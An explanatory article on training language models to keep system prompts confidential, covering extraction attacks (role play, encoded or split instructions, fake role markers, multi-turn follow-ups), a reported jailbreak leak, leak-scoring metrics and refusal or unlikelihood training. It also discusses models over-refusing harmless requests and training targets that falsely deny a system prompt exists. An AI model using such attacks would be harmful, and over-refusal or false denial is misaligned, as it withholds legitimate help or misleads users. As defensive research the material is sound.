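# Training language models not to reveal their system prompts: leak penalties, task losses and extraction tests

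## What a system prompt leak is and how it is scored

A system prompt is the text that the operator of a language-model service places before a conversation to set the model's role and rules. It may name the product, set the tone, list the tools the model can call and specify what to refuse. Users usually do not see it. A system prompt leak happens when an outsider obtains that text or learns what it says, typically because the model reveals it in an answer. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) mentions an early case in which a Twitter user claimed to have found the prompts behind Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot Chat.

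An operator who wants to prevent system prompt leaks can filter the model's output, add an instruction to the prompt not to reveal it, or have the model trained not to reveal it. Training requires an objective and a way to measure whether that objective reduced leaks. Measuring this is difficult because commonly used scores can rank the same answers in opposite orders.

### How the model reads the prompt

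A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each answer, the service joins the system prompt and the user's message into one sequence of tokens, and the model extends that sequence one token at a time. Some models, such as GPT-4, receive special markers showing where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins. Others, such as GPT-3 and the first LLaMA, received the two texts without markers between them.

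The markers show the model who wrote what, but attackers can still extract the operator's words. Zhang and colleagues attacked eleven models using prompts whose text they knew. They recovered at least 90% of the prompt in 87.5% of cases from GPT-3.5 and 86.0% from GPT-4, both of which use markers. For Vicuna models, which do not use markers, the rate was between 83.5% and 94.5%. These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the system prompt still sits at the start of the same sequence.

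The model can copy from the system prompt because it has to read it. The attention mechanism lets the model draw on all earlier tokens at every step, and models reliably learn in training to look for an earlier occurrence of the current words and raise the probability of whatever followed them. Once an answer contains the first few words of the prompt, the model can easily reproduce the rest. The same ability lets a model quote a clause from a contract or repeat a line of code with one character corrected, so a developer cannot simply remove it.

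Training adjusts the model's parameters so as to lower a number, the loss. The standard choice for language models is next-token cross-entropy. Write *s* for the system prompt, *u* for the user's message, *y*₁ to *y*_T for the tokens of the answer in a training example, and *p*_θ for the probabilities that a model with parameters θ assigns:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid s, u, y_{<t})$$

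A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one to which it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so lowering the loss means making the example answers more probable. When those are ordinary helpful answers, the formula is the task loss. It has no term for secrecy, so if the example answers quote their context, the loss rewards quoting, no matter who wrote the quoted passage. A researcher can also use the system prompt's own words as *y*, without training on them, and a low loss then means that the model is likely to recite them.

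### Why operators want confidentiality

Developers want to keep system prompts secret partly for commercial reasons. Many products run on a model that competitors can also rent, so most of what distinguishes the product is in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues say that someone who has the prompt can essentially replicate the behaviour of the prompted model, and they note that people buy and sell prompts on marketplaces. Prompts have also grown longer. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts that now include tool definitions, execution logic and safety rules, with production examples of more than 4,000 tokens.

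Operators also worry about what an attacker could do with the rules. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) includes *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* in its list of risks for language-model applications. The entry gives the example of a bank whose chatbot prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000 and a total loan amount of $10,000. An attacker who knows these figures can look for a way around them. In another scenario, the prompt contains credentials for a tool, and the attacker uses them elsewhere. *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) adds that a leak from a model working as an agent may reveal calls to internal software and the system's architecture.

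OWASP's advice considerably weakens the security argument. According to the entry, a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and should not serve as a security control. OWASP recommends keeping credentials in systems the model cannot read and checking permissions in deterministic, auditable code. On this view, if a password leaks from a prompt, the mistake was putting it there. OWASP also says that training a model not to reveal its prompt can be effective but is no guarantee, and prefers an independent check on the output.

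This seems right, and it leaves training with a fairly narrow use. Training can reasonably protect text whose disclosure would harm the operator without giving anyone access to a system, such as detailed instructions that a competitor would otherwise have to work out alone. A lower leak rate is worth having for such text even if it never reaches zero, but it does not make it safe to keep a password in the prompt.

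A case from November 2026 shows how much text a leak may involve. Within hours of Anthropic releasing Claude Fable 5.2, Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker (someone who gets models to break their rules), posted on GitHub what purported to be its full system prompt. A report on the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网), *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), gives the length as 953,659 characters. About 196,000 of these are rules on behaviour, memory and safety, about 330,000 describe 128 tools, and about 428,000 are instructions for 44 built-in skills. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives 950k characters and also credits Pliny, so the two accounts share one origin. Neither cites confirmation from Anthropic.

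According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core system prompt for current models. That version applies in some chats with web search turned off, and other chats run on unpublished versions. The published texts are substantial. For example, the entry of 9 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 among the current models and covers product facts, grounds for refusal, tone, medical questions and political even-handedness.

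The published prompts also have substantial gaps. In September, Willison (2026) noted in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic publishes the prompts of Claude.ai and the mobile apps but not those of Claude Code or Cowork. He then asked Fable 5.1 about a conversation-ending tool that the published prompt no longer mentioned. The model described the rules for using the tool and attributed them to a separate block, one of several that the service adds depending on which features are switched on. If that account was accurate, it was a small leak, but nobody outside Anthropic can score it because they don't have the original to compare it with.

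The ifeng report emphasizes the thirty-to-one ratio in length between the leaked text and a published prompt of 31,881 characters. But it also says that Pliny got the text by breaking into Claude Code, whose prompt Anthropic does not publish, so the report may well be comparing text from two different products.

### What the attacker can see and do

Researchers usually assume an attacker with no more access than a customer has. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker can send about 100 messages and read the answers, but cannot see the model's weights or token probabilities. The service starts afresh after each message. Their full attack took 105 messages and cost less than a dollar per prompt on GPT-4. Li and colleagues keep these limits and add stricter ones to reflect current products, where the user may see only a final, processed output while the model's reasoning and tool calls stay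 hidden. For an agent that operates a phone or a browser, the output may be only an action on the screen. Li and colleagues also stop the attack and count it as failed as soon as the service recognises the attempt and refuses.

Asking repeatedly can mean opening many new conversations or asking again within one. Agarwal and colleagues tested the second approach on ten models of the time. The first attempt succeeded in 17.7% of cases on average, and a follow-up in the same conversation raised this to 86.2%. These figures include leaks of documents that the service had retrieved for the question, as well as leaks of the instructions. Still, testing a defence only on opening messages would have understated its leak rate several times over.

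Fresh conversations also matter because they let an attacker keep trying. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is 99.4%. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true probability would be lower, but a patient attacker can still be almost certain to extract the prompt even when the average success rate is low. Papers differ in whether they report the average rate or the result of repeated attempts. *PSM* (2025) gives the mean success rate over a set of attacks, while Zhang and colleagues pool an attacker's attempts and score the single best guess.

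Models can invent system prompts that read just like real ones. A developer testing a trained model can catch this by comparing the answer with the true prompt, but an attacker has to decide whether to believe it. Zhang and colleagues dealt with the attacker's problem by training a small model to check whether different attempts on the same service gave consistent text, reasoning that invented prompts vary more than copied ones. For most of the models they examined, over 90% of the extractions that this check accepted were genuine.

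Some leaks do not pass through the model's answers. In July 2026, OSV's *PYSEC 2026 2741* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, recorded that the chat interface Open WebUI sent system prompts set by an administrator to any ordinary user who logged in, which no change to the model's training would have prevented.

### The scores

Take an invented system prompt of twenty words, the last of which is a code that a tester has planted:

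> You are Nell, a cooking assistant. Recommend only pans made by Harbour. Never mention prices. The reference code is KESTREL-42.

Suppose that an extraction attack produces one of these outputs:

- **Copy:** "Sure, here are my instructions:" and then the twenty words unchanged.
- **Paraphrase:** "I'm called Nell and I help people cook. When someone needs a pan I suggest Harbour products, and I keep quiet about what things cost."
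- **Unrelated guess:** "You are a helpful assistant. Answer the user's questions politely and never mention the company's internal policies."

The guess comes from a model that never had the prompt. In the table below, the first two columns and the last come from counting words. The embedding similarity and judge entries are only expected results, because the actual scores depend on the models that do the scoring.

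| Output | Every sentence present | ROUGE-L recall | Embedding similarity | Judge, 1 to 10 | Code recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | yes | 1.00 | near 1 | 10 | yes |
| Paraphrase | no | 0.15 | high | about 7 | no |
| Unrelated guess | no | 0.35 | middling | 1 or 2 | no |

The strictest score is exact match. Zhang and colleagues count a success when every sentence of the prompt *p* occurs as a substring of the attacker's guess *g*. They check sentence by sentence because models often open with a phrase of assent or add numbering, and either would make a comparison of the whole string fail. A changed capital letter or an extra space still makes the match fail.

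ROUGE-L recall is more forgiving. It rests on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed:

$$\text{recall}(p, g) = \frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(p, g)|}{|p|}$$

The result is roughly the share of the prompt's words that leaked. If case and punctuation are ignored, the paraphrase above contains three of the prompt's twenty words in order (*Nell*, *a*, *Harbour*), so it scores 0.15. Zhang and colleagues count a score of 0.9 or higher as a leak, and *PSM* uses the same threshold.

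Both scores are meant to detect verbatim leaks, but they can give very different results on the same outputs. Zhang and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat on 153 prompts that assign the model a role. They found that 14.4% of the prompts leaked when scored by exact match and 76.5% when scored by ROUGE-L recall. A developer who reported only the exact-match figure would make a leaky model seem fairly safe.

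Recall ignores any output text that is not in the prompt, so a long, rambling answer can match parts of the prompt by accident. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) therefore also computes precision, which divides the length of the same subsequence by the length of the output, and uses the lower of the two scores. The copy above then scores 0.80, because its five opening words are not in the prompt.

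A fixed threshold also suits short prompts better than long ones. If the reported breakdown of the Fable 5.2 text is correct, an answer that recited all of the behaviour, memory and safety rules and nothing else would cover about a fifth of it, and a 90% threshold would record no leak. Agarwal and colleagues instead scored the prompt's instructions and retrieved documents separately and reported which had leaked. Separate scoring looks close to necessary for long prompts.

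None of the word-based scores catches a semantic leak, which reveals the prompt's content in different words. Researchers have two main tools for detecting these leaks, embedding similarity and ratings by another language model. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* lists both alongside word overlap in its general classification of text scores.

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the prompt's vector and the output's vector, and a score of 1 means they point in the same direction. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which studies leaks of retrieved documents rather than system prompts, reports this score alongside ROUGE-L because the cosine detects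 content close in meaning, while ROUGE-L detects near-verbatim copying.

However, similar vectors do not guarantee the same meaning, and negation is a known weak point. An example from Li and colleagues shows the risk of relying on a single score. The true text instructs an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. An extracted version that instructs the agent to refuse each of these tasks gets a ROUGE-L of 84.00 out of 100, while one that states the task correctly in different words and layout gets 27.27. BERTScore, which compares embeddings of individual words, also scores the reversed version higher, at 96.72 to 86.53. Li and colleagues therefore give more weight to comparisons of whole sentences and check how many of the prompt's structural keywords (identities, domain terms, constraints) appear in the extracted text.

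A judge model can in principle notice the reversal. The evaluator shows this second language model the prompt and the output and asks it for a rating, for example from 1 (nothing in common) to 10 (complete disclosure). *PSM* instead asks for a "yes" if the output contains a paraphrase of the prompt and a "no" if it does not fully preserve the meaning. Under that rule, the paraphrase from Nell would get a "no" because it leaves out the code, even though it gives away the role and both restrictions. A ten-point scale can record partial leaks, but the line between a 6 and a 7 is arbitrary.

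The evidence on how far to trust judges is mixed and rather old. Agarwal and colleagues compared a GPT-4 judge with ROUGE-L recall on a small human-labelled sample. ROUGE-L had the higher balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on leaks and on non-leaks), scoring 0.92 against the judge's 0.82 on first attempts and 0.87 against 0.71 on follow-ups. Current judges are much stronger models than GPT-4, so the ranking may no longer hold. Scores also depend on the wording of the judge's instructions. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reported lower scores when it reused the instructions written for human raters than when it used instructions written for the judge.

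The planted code avoids most of these arguments. The tester puts a random string into the prompt and checks whether the output contains it. A model is very unlikely to produce KESTREL-42 by chance, and a longer random string makes the chance negligible, so a match is close to proof of a leak. The absence of a match is much weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because the paraphrase reveals every instruction Nell has and still passes the test. A model could also write the code backwards or letter by letter, which a simple search would not find.

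Li and colleagues propose scoring a leak by what the extracted prompt can be used for, as well as by how closely its text matches the original. One of their measures addresses the worry about copied products by comparing the original service's answers with those of a model running on the extracted prompt. Another takes the success rate of a further attack, such as hijacking the agent's task, when the attacker has the extracted prompt and subtracts the success rate without it. These measures are closer to operators' concerns than any similarity score, but they take more work to run, and the second depends on which further attack the tester picks. Leaks that appear only as small shifts in the probabilities of the model's answers need likelihood tests instead.

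### Why a score needs a floor

In the table, the unrelated guess has a higher ROUGE-L recall than the paraphrase (0.35 against 0.15), although whoever wrote the guess knew nothing about Nell. The seven matching words are *you*, *are*, *a*, *assistant*, *never*, *mention* and *the*, which appear in many system prompts. A recall of 0.35 for this prompt is therefore not evidence of a leak, but a reader without the guess for comparison could easily mistake it for a partial leak.

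The effect can be large in real data. *RAGLeak* (2026), which also studies retrieved documents, reports a benign baseline alongside its attacks. On emails, the baseline ROUGE-L is 0.07 and no case passes the paper's threshold of 0.5 for a successful extraction. On a collection of computer code, the baseline is 0.46 and 43% to 44% of cases pass, probably in large part because code repeats the same keywords and patterns. An attack with a 50% success rate on that collection would beat the baseline by only 6 to 7 percentage points.

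For system prompts, a sensible floor is the score of a guess by the same model without the prompt, given only what any visitor knows, such as that the product is a cooking assistant. Semantic scores need a stricter baseline because, as OWASP points out, attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules by using the application. A customer who asked Nell about pans for ten minutes would notice that she recommends only Harbour and never quotes a price. If a judge rates that customer's summary a 6, a 6 for an extraction attack means the attacker learned nothing beyond what ordinary use reveals, and no leak penalty could bring the rating much lower without changing how Nell behaves.

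## Teaching the model to decline: training examples and target answers

The simplest way to train a model against extraction attacks is to show it examples of attacks together with the answers it should give. In this method, called supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training a finished model on a smaller set of chosen conversations. The loss is still next-token cross-entropy, but in the new examples a request for the system prompt is followed by a refusal instead of a helpful reply.

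Agarwal and colleagues put the cost of fine-tuning a small model this way at under $200. The main difficulty is choosing the training examples. Published results range from no effect to a large one.

### Building the training set

Each example has a system prompt, a user's message and a target answer. The system prompts should vary in length, subject and tone, because a model trained only on prompts for cooking assistants may learn behaviour specific to cooking assistants. Operators rarely share many real prompts, so researchers often generate their own. In the first version of *Whispers in the Machine*, Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) began with 21 handwritten prompts that told a model to guard a secret key. They attacked a model running on one of these prompts, and whenever the key leaked, they had a second model write a stricter prompt. Repeating this gave them 1,300 prompts. All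 of these derive from the same 21 and focus on protecting the key, whereas a production prompt may have only one line about secrecy among hundreds.

The training examples also need extraction attempts. Those written by people are more varied, but language models produce them faster. Agarwal and colleagues combined instructions generated by GPT-4 with inputs from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password out of a model. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a few sample attempts and had it write more.

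If every training example is an attack, the model can reach a low loss by refusing everything. The developer therefore adds harmless requests that resemble attacks. For example, summarizing text the user has just pasted requires the model to draw closely on its context, and explaining what the assistant can do requires a description that overlaps with the system prompt. The most useful harmless examples differ from an attack in only one respect. For instance, the set can pair each request to repeat the operator's text with a request to repeat the user's own, so that the model can't decide whether to refuse from the word "repeat" alone.

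Wallace and colleagues generated harmless questions about the system prompt, such as whether the model has a browser tool, and trained the model to answer them. OpenAI researchers later varied the system prompt as well. In *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), some prompts state a password and add that it is not confidential, and a model that refuses to give it fails the example. The word "password" also appears in examples where the password is confidential, so the model has to use what the operator wrote about the password to do well.

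When Guo and colleagues left the harmless examples out of training, the average score for resisting conflicting instructions rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957. But the score for complying with harmless lookalikes fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and a helpfulness score on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613. A developer who measured only resistance would have picked the worse model. Guo and colleagues trained with rewards instead of fixed target answers, but a model trained on fixed answers can also learn to refuse harmless lookalikes.

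Finally, the developer sets some examples aside for testing, preferably whole types of attack. For example, the developer could train on direct requests and role play, then test on encoded requests. This is closer to what an operator faces, since the attacker chooses the method. A random split makes the test too easy because, if a language model has written a thousand variations on one trick, near-copies of the training attempts end up in the test. Variants of one system prompt should likewise stay on the same side of the split.

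### Choosing the target answer

The developer also has to decide what the model should say. Suppose a customer asks Nell, the invented cooking assistant, for a good frying pan and in the same message asks for her instructions. Four kinds of target answer are possible:

| Target | Example | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | Nothing, including about pans |
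| Partial answer | "I can't share my instructions, but I help with cooking and only recommend Harbour pans." | The role and one restriction |
| Continuing the task | "For everyday frying, I'd go for a Harbour steel pan." | Nothing beyond ordinary use |
| False denial | "I don't have any instructions." | Something untrue |

A plain refusal is easy to write and check. One training example from Wallace and colleagues has the target "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Evertz and colleagues used one fixed sentence announcing that the model had detected a prompt injection attack (an attempt to override the operator's instructions with others). A fixed sentence lets an attacker see at once which attempts have failed, and an innocent customer who receives this one is accused of an attack.

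Continuing the task suits messages that combine a genuine question with an attempt to extract the system prompt. Wallace and colleagues want the model to ignore a conflicting instruction when it can and to refuse only when it has no other way to proceed. They use a method called context ignorance, which trains the model to give the answer it would have given without the conflicting instruction. If the customer asks only for the system prompt, the model has no task to continue and has to address the request.

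Wallace and colleagues used context ignorance to create target answers for extraction attempts, prompting a model to refuse as if it could not see the system prompt. In one of their examples, a user asks about the chat's opening message and the target answer is "This is the first message of the chat." This is false because the system prompt came first, though the user probably cannot tell. Fine-tuning on such targets rewards the model for misdescribing its own context.

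An honest refusal seems a better target than a false denial, because it protects the same text without misleading anyone. A customer who hears that Nell has no instructions may take her recommendation of Harbour pans as impartial advice. A false denial also deprives the operator's own staff of information when they are looking for a fault. A refusal does confirm that a system prompt exists, but an attacker learns very little from this, since they can assume that almost any product has one. Developers who have a model generate their targets should look for denials and remove them.

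OpenAI's own commitments also favour declining to recite a system message over denying that it exists, though only for some products. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October release of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that people should have transparency into the important rules behind a model's behaviour and the reasons for them, and promises further transparency when OpenAI adapts that behaviour significantly, for example through system messages. Denying that a system message exists fits badly with this promise, but a model can decline to recite the text and still keep the promise, provided that the user can find out the important rules some other way. However, the promise covers only OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, and not what another company's chatbot says about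 its sponsor.

Partial answers are the most informative for users and the hardest for developers to label. Wallace and colleagues train the model to refuse explicit requests for the system prompt or for secrets in it, and to answer "basic inquiries" about it. Many questions fall between these two categories. For example, a customer has good reason to ask whether Nell recommends only one brand, but an honest answer reveals one of her rules. Enough such answers would amount to a semantic leak.

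The operator can mark which facts are confidential, and the developer can write target answers that follow the marking. What the model keeps secret then depends on its current prompt. If the developer trains the model to refuse every explicit request for its prompt, it will also refuse when the operator doesn't mind, for example because the prompt is already public.

### Results from refusals alone

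Agarwal and colleagues report the clearest failure. They fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a small open model, on more than 1,300 leak attempts paired with polite refusals. They then ran the two-step test described earlier, in which the attacker attaches a leak attempt to a genuine question, then complains in the same conversation that the model forgot to comply. Leak rates before and after training were 26.2% and 28.6% on the first attempt, and 95.5% and 97.2% on the follow-up. Like the study's other figures, these include leaked documents. With all of the paper's prompt-level defences on, both versions leaked in at most 0.2% of cases, so the training made no visible difference there either.

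Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the training set was too small or that the model could not recognise attacks that look harmless. A mismatch between training and testing may also have contributed. Their test attempts come after a question that the model should answer, and are requests for the prompt worded as a routine documentation task. If the training attempts were mostly explicit requests on their own, as the paper's description suggests, the model had little practice in separating a legitimate question from the attempt that follows it.

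Evertz and colleagues found that refusal training can protect a model against the attacks included in the training. Their secret was a random four-digit key in the system prompt, so the results concern a short secret, not the whole prompt. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on combinations of a system prompt containing the key, an attack and the fixed warning sentence. They then ran each of eight published attack types 100 times, one message at a time, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the key or a second model could work out the key from it. The figures below come only from the first version of the paper, because the current version no longer reports this training.

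| Attack type | No training | Trained on this attack only | Trained on the other seven | Trained on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction split into pieces | 37 | ≤1 | 15 | 10 |
| Encoded instruction | 24 | ≤1 | 20 | 26 |
| Jailbreak by role play and similar means | 17 | 18 | 25 | 10 |
| Another language | 33 | ≤1 | 31 | 15 |
| Fake role markers | 21 | 63 | 25 | 16 |
| Masked words | 56 | ≤1 | 64 | 19 |
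| Scrambled spelling | 13 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Computed suffix | 11 | 7 | 5 | 40 |
| Average | 26.5 | 12.75 | 24.5 | 17.5 |

The numbers are successes out of 100. Training on one attack almost eliminated it in four of the eight cases, which shows that a model can learn to refuse a particular trick from examples. But training against fake role markers tripled that attack's success rate. Evertz and colleagues point out that the markers belong to OpenAI's models, not Llama. This may explain why the attack is unusual, but it hardly explains the increase. Training on all eight attacks gave a smaller average reduction and made the computed suffix almost four times as successful as before.

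The column for the other seven attacks shows how the model handled a held-out attack, a type not used in its training. Averaged over the eight held-out attacks, the success rate fell by just 2 points, from 26.5% to 24.5%. Evertz and colleagues report more robustness in five of the eight cases and conclude that the method can in principle generalise. This reading is generous, because four of the five reductions are between 2 and 6 points, which chance could easily produce in 100 trials. Only the reduction for split instructions is clearly larger.

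Before this training, Llama 2 revealed the key even without an attack, in 14 of 100 answers to harmless questions such as whether it liked pineapple on pizza. GPT-4 Turbo, which Evertz and colleagues tested without extra training, leaked in 3.8% of attacks on average. The gains on Llama 2 are therefore weak evidence of what the same training would do for a model that starts with a much lower leak rate.

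Training on all eight attacks had severe side effects. The model's accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, fell from 80.7% to 51.2%, about the same as guessing at random. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the sensible continuation of a short text, it fell from 75.4% to 55.9%. The training format allowed only attacks, and every example ended in the same sentence. The lack of ordinary conversations therefore quite likely caused much of the damage, although the paper reports no run that included them to confirm this.

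### Training an order of priority among instructions

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI treated extraction as one case of a more general problem. They argued that models gave the operator's text and the user's text the same priority, and that many attacks exploit this. Their remedy, the instruction hierarchy, ranks the system prompt above the user's message, and the user's message above text returned by tools such as web search. The model should follow lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones and disregard those that conflict.

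Extraction fits this ranking only if the operator wants the prompt kept secret. Wallace and colleagues justify including it by noting that many developers explicitly tell the model not to reveal the system prompt. They go further in their training data, where the target answer to any explicit request for the prompt is a refusal.

They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with supervised examples and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training. The data included extraction attempts, several kinds of prompt injection, and many compatible instructions that the model should follow. For comparison, they trained a second copy on the general capability data without the hierarchy examples. The two copies performed about the same on standard tests of knowledge and language.

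The extraction test used attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts to defend a password and messages to break the defence. An answer counted as a leak if it contained more than half of the individual words of the system prompt. On this measure, the hierarchy training improved resistance by 63%. Because the measure is based on matching words, the figure mostly reflects verbatim leaks.

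They kept attempts to extract passwords or other private information out of the training data, then tested on two sets of password attacks. Resistance improved on both. The largest gain they report across all their held-out tests is 34%, but those tests also include jailbreaks and instructions planted in tool outputs, so the gain on password attacks is at most 34%. The password attacks are also a fairly easy held-out test, because asking for a password in the system prompt closely resembles asking for the system prompt, and the right answer is the same.

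The training made the model worse at answering harmless questions about its own system prompt, even though the training data included such questions with helpful answers. Wallace and colleagues expected more data to fix this over-refusal, in which the model declines harmless requests that resemble attacks.

Wallace and colleagues also tried a system prompt that spelled out the hierarchy and told the model to decline politely when asked for its instructions. This protected far less than the training did, although adding it to the trained model sometimes helped a little more. Their results are more favorable to fine-tuning than the Phi-3-mini result, but they also used a larger model, a more varied set of conflicts and a stage of reinforcement learning. No published experiment separates the effects of these differences.

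Both studies used models that developers have long since replaced. More recent work has kept the hierarchy but moved away from fixed target answers. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) took models that already reason before answering and added an instruction to consider how the system prompt and the user's message relate. It trained them on 7,192 examples, with both compatible and conflicting instructions, and based the reward on results that could be checked automatically. Guo and colleagues object that many of these tasks are hard in themselves, that the attacks are fixed and rather mild, and that the data encourage over-refusal. They are presenting a rival dataset, but readers can check the first two objections against the study's design.

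Guo and colleagues built their training examples from simple tasks whose results a short program can check. In some tasks the model has to hide the system prompt, a PIN or a password, and in others it has to follow unrelated rules, such as writing valid code in a given format. During training, a second model writes attacks, tries them on the current version of the model and revises them, so the attacks get harder as the model improves. The ranking now has four levels, with the developer's message between the system message and the user's. On OpenAI's platform, an outside operator's text usually goes into the developer's message, so the results for that level matter most here.

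Training GPT-5-Mini in this way raised its resistance to Tensor Trust attacks from 0.76 to 0.91 when the protective text was in the developer's message, and from 0.86 to 0.94 when it was in the system message. The original model already scored 0.98 or better on password attacks from Gandalf, so that test could not show much improvement. Compliance hardly changed (0.91 before and 0.90 after) on a harmless version of Tensor Trust, in which the higher-ranked text permits what the user asks.

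Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them adjust their attempts after each answer. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, compared with 33). This is a substantial improvement, and much stronger evidence than results from a fixed list of old attacks. But these rates cover all 19 types of task, including banned words and output formats, and the paper does not break them down by type, so the leak rate for system prompts alone could be higher or lower.

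### Why the loss is indirect

Refusal training protects a text indirectly. It lowers the cross-entropy loss ℒ(θ) given earlier on a target refusal *y\** of *T* tokens. The system prompt *s* enters that loss only as part of the model's input, and no term marks its words as secret. If Evertz and colleagues had changed the key in one of their examples to a different number, the target answer would have stayed the same.

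The loss can still reduce leaks, because probabilities add up to one. If the model gives the refusal a high probability, little is left for every other answer, including those that leak:

$$P(\text{leak} \mid s, u) \le 1 - p_\theta(y^* \mid s, u) = 1 - e^{-T\mathcal{L}(\theta)}$$

For a refusal of 10 tokens with an average loss of 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.095, so at most 9.5% of answers sampled directly from these probabilities can leak. This bound holds only for the system prompt and message in the example. It doesn't cover a new attack, for which the model's answer probabilities may be different.

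The loss also treats all answers other than the target alike. If the model gives the same probability to the first word of a leak and the first word of a harmless partial answer, a training step pushes both down equally. This is one reason refusal training can easily teach the model to decline requests it should answer.

Training on refusals also doesn't directly teach the model to stop once it has begun to reveal the prompt. Each term of the loss assumes that the answer so far matches the refusal, so the loss never measures what the model would do after an answer has begun "You are Nell, a cooking assistant". At that point, copying the next word is easy. The training may still reduce copying somewhat, because the same parameters produce every token. But if an attack gets the answer to begin differently, for instance in another language or inside a block of code, the model's ability to copy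 may be largely intact.

Evertz and colleagues defined a loss that is infinite whenever someone can extract the secret key from the model's answer, and otherwise equals the cross-entropy with the warning sentence. The infinite value can't be used for training in this form because it gives no direction in which to change the parameters. In practice, they fine-tuned on examples that ended in the warning, which leaves only the cross-entropy.

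Preference training can include the unwanted answer in the loss. Direct preference optimization, for example, takes two answers to the same conversation and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies this method to a five-level instruction hierarchy. Its version also takes into account how serious a violation is, with overriding the highest-ranked instructions considered the worst. The paper covers instruction conflicts in general, but a developer could use a refusal as the preferred answer and a recital of the system prompt as the rejected one. Training would then push the model to make the operator's own words less likely.

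## Lowering the probability of the prompt's own words

Refusal training raises the probability of a safe answer and makes the words of the system prompt less likely only as a side effect. A developer can also target those words directly by adding a leak penalty, a term in the training loss that grows as the words become more likely. Unlikelihood, gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO) could each serve as the penalty. Researchers developed these losses to stop models repeating themselves, to remove memorised text and to teach models which answers people prefer. No known study has used any of them to train a model to keep its system prompt secret, so the case for doing so rests on results from those other tasks and on arithmetic.

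Suppose a user sends an extraction attempt *u*, and the model has so far answered with the opening tokens of the system prompt *s*. The probability that it continues with the prompt's next token is its copy probability:

$$p_t = p_\theta(s_t \mid s, u, s_{<t})$$

Nell's prompt begins "You are Nell". If each word is one token and their copy probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the model recites all three with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

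### Unlikelihood and gradient ascent

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. At each step, their loss takes a list of unwanted tokens and penalises the model for giving them probability. For a system prompt, the unwanted token is the one that would continue the copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t}\log(1-p_t)$$

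The three words contribute 2.303, 1.609 and 0.693, so the penalty is about 4.61. It falls to zero as the copy probabilities do.

Gradient ascent is simpler. Ordinary training changes the parameters so as to lower the cross-entropy on a text, and gradient ascent changes them so as to raise it. This is the same as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \sum_{t}\log p_t$$

which is log 0.36, or about −1.02, for the three words. This loss has no lowest value, because log *p* goes to minus infinity as *p* goes to zero.

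The two losses also differ in how strongly they push down the copied token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability *p*. The gradient with respect to that logit has magnitude *p* for unlikelihood and 1 − *p* for gradient ascent, so unlikelihood pushes hardest when the token is likely and gradient ascent when it is unlikely.

| | You | are | Nell | A word already at 0.01 |
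|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy probability | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Push under unlikelihood | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Push under gradient ascent | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

Unlikelihood training pushes hardest on the words most likely to leak and eases off as they become rare, while gradient ascent pushes gently on likely words and at almost full strength on improbable ones. If a word starts with probability 0.9, only its own logit changes, and each step lowers that logit by exactly the size of the push, then after 100 steps the word's probability is about 0.01 under unlikelihood training and below 10⁻³⁵ under gradient ascent. Almost all of the logit's fall under gradient ascent comes after the word has stopped being a realistic risk.

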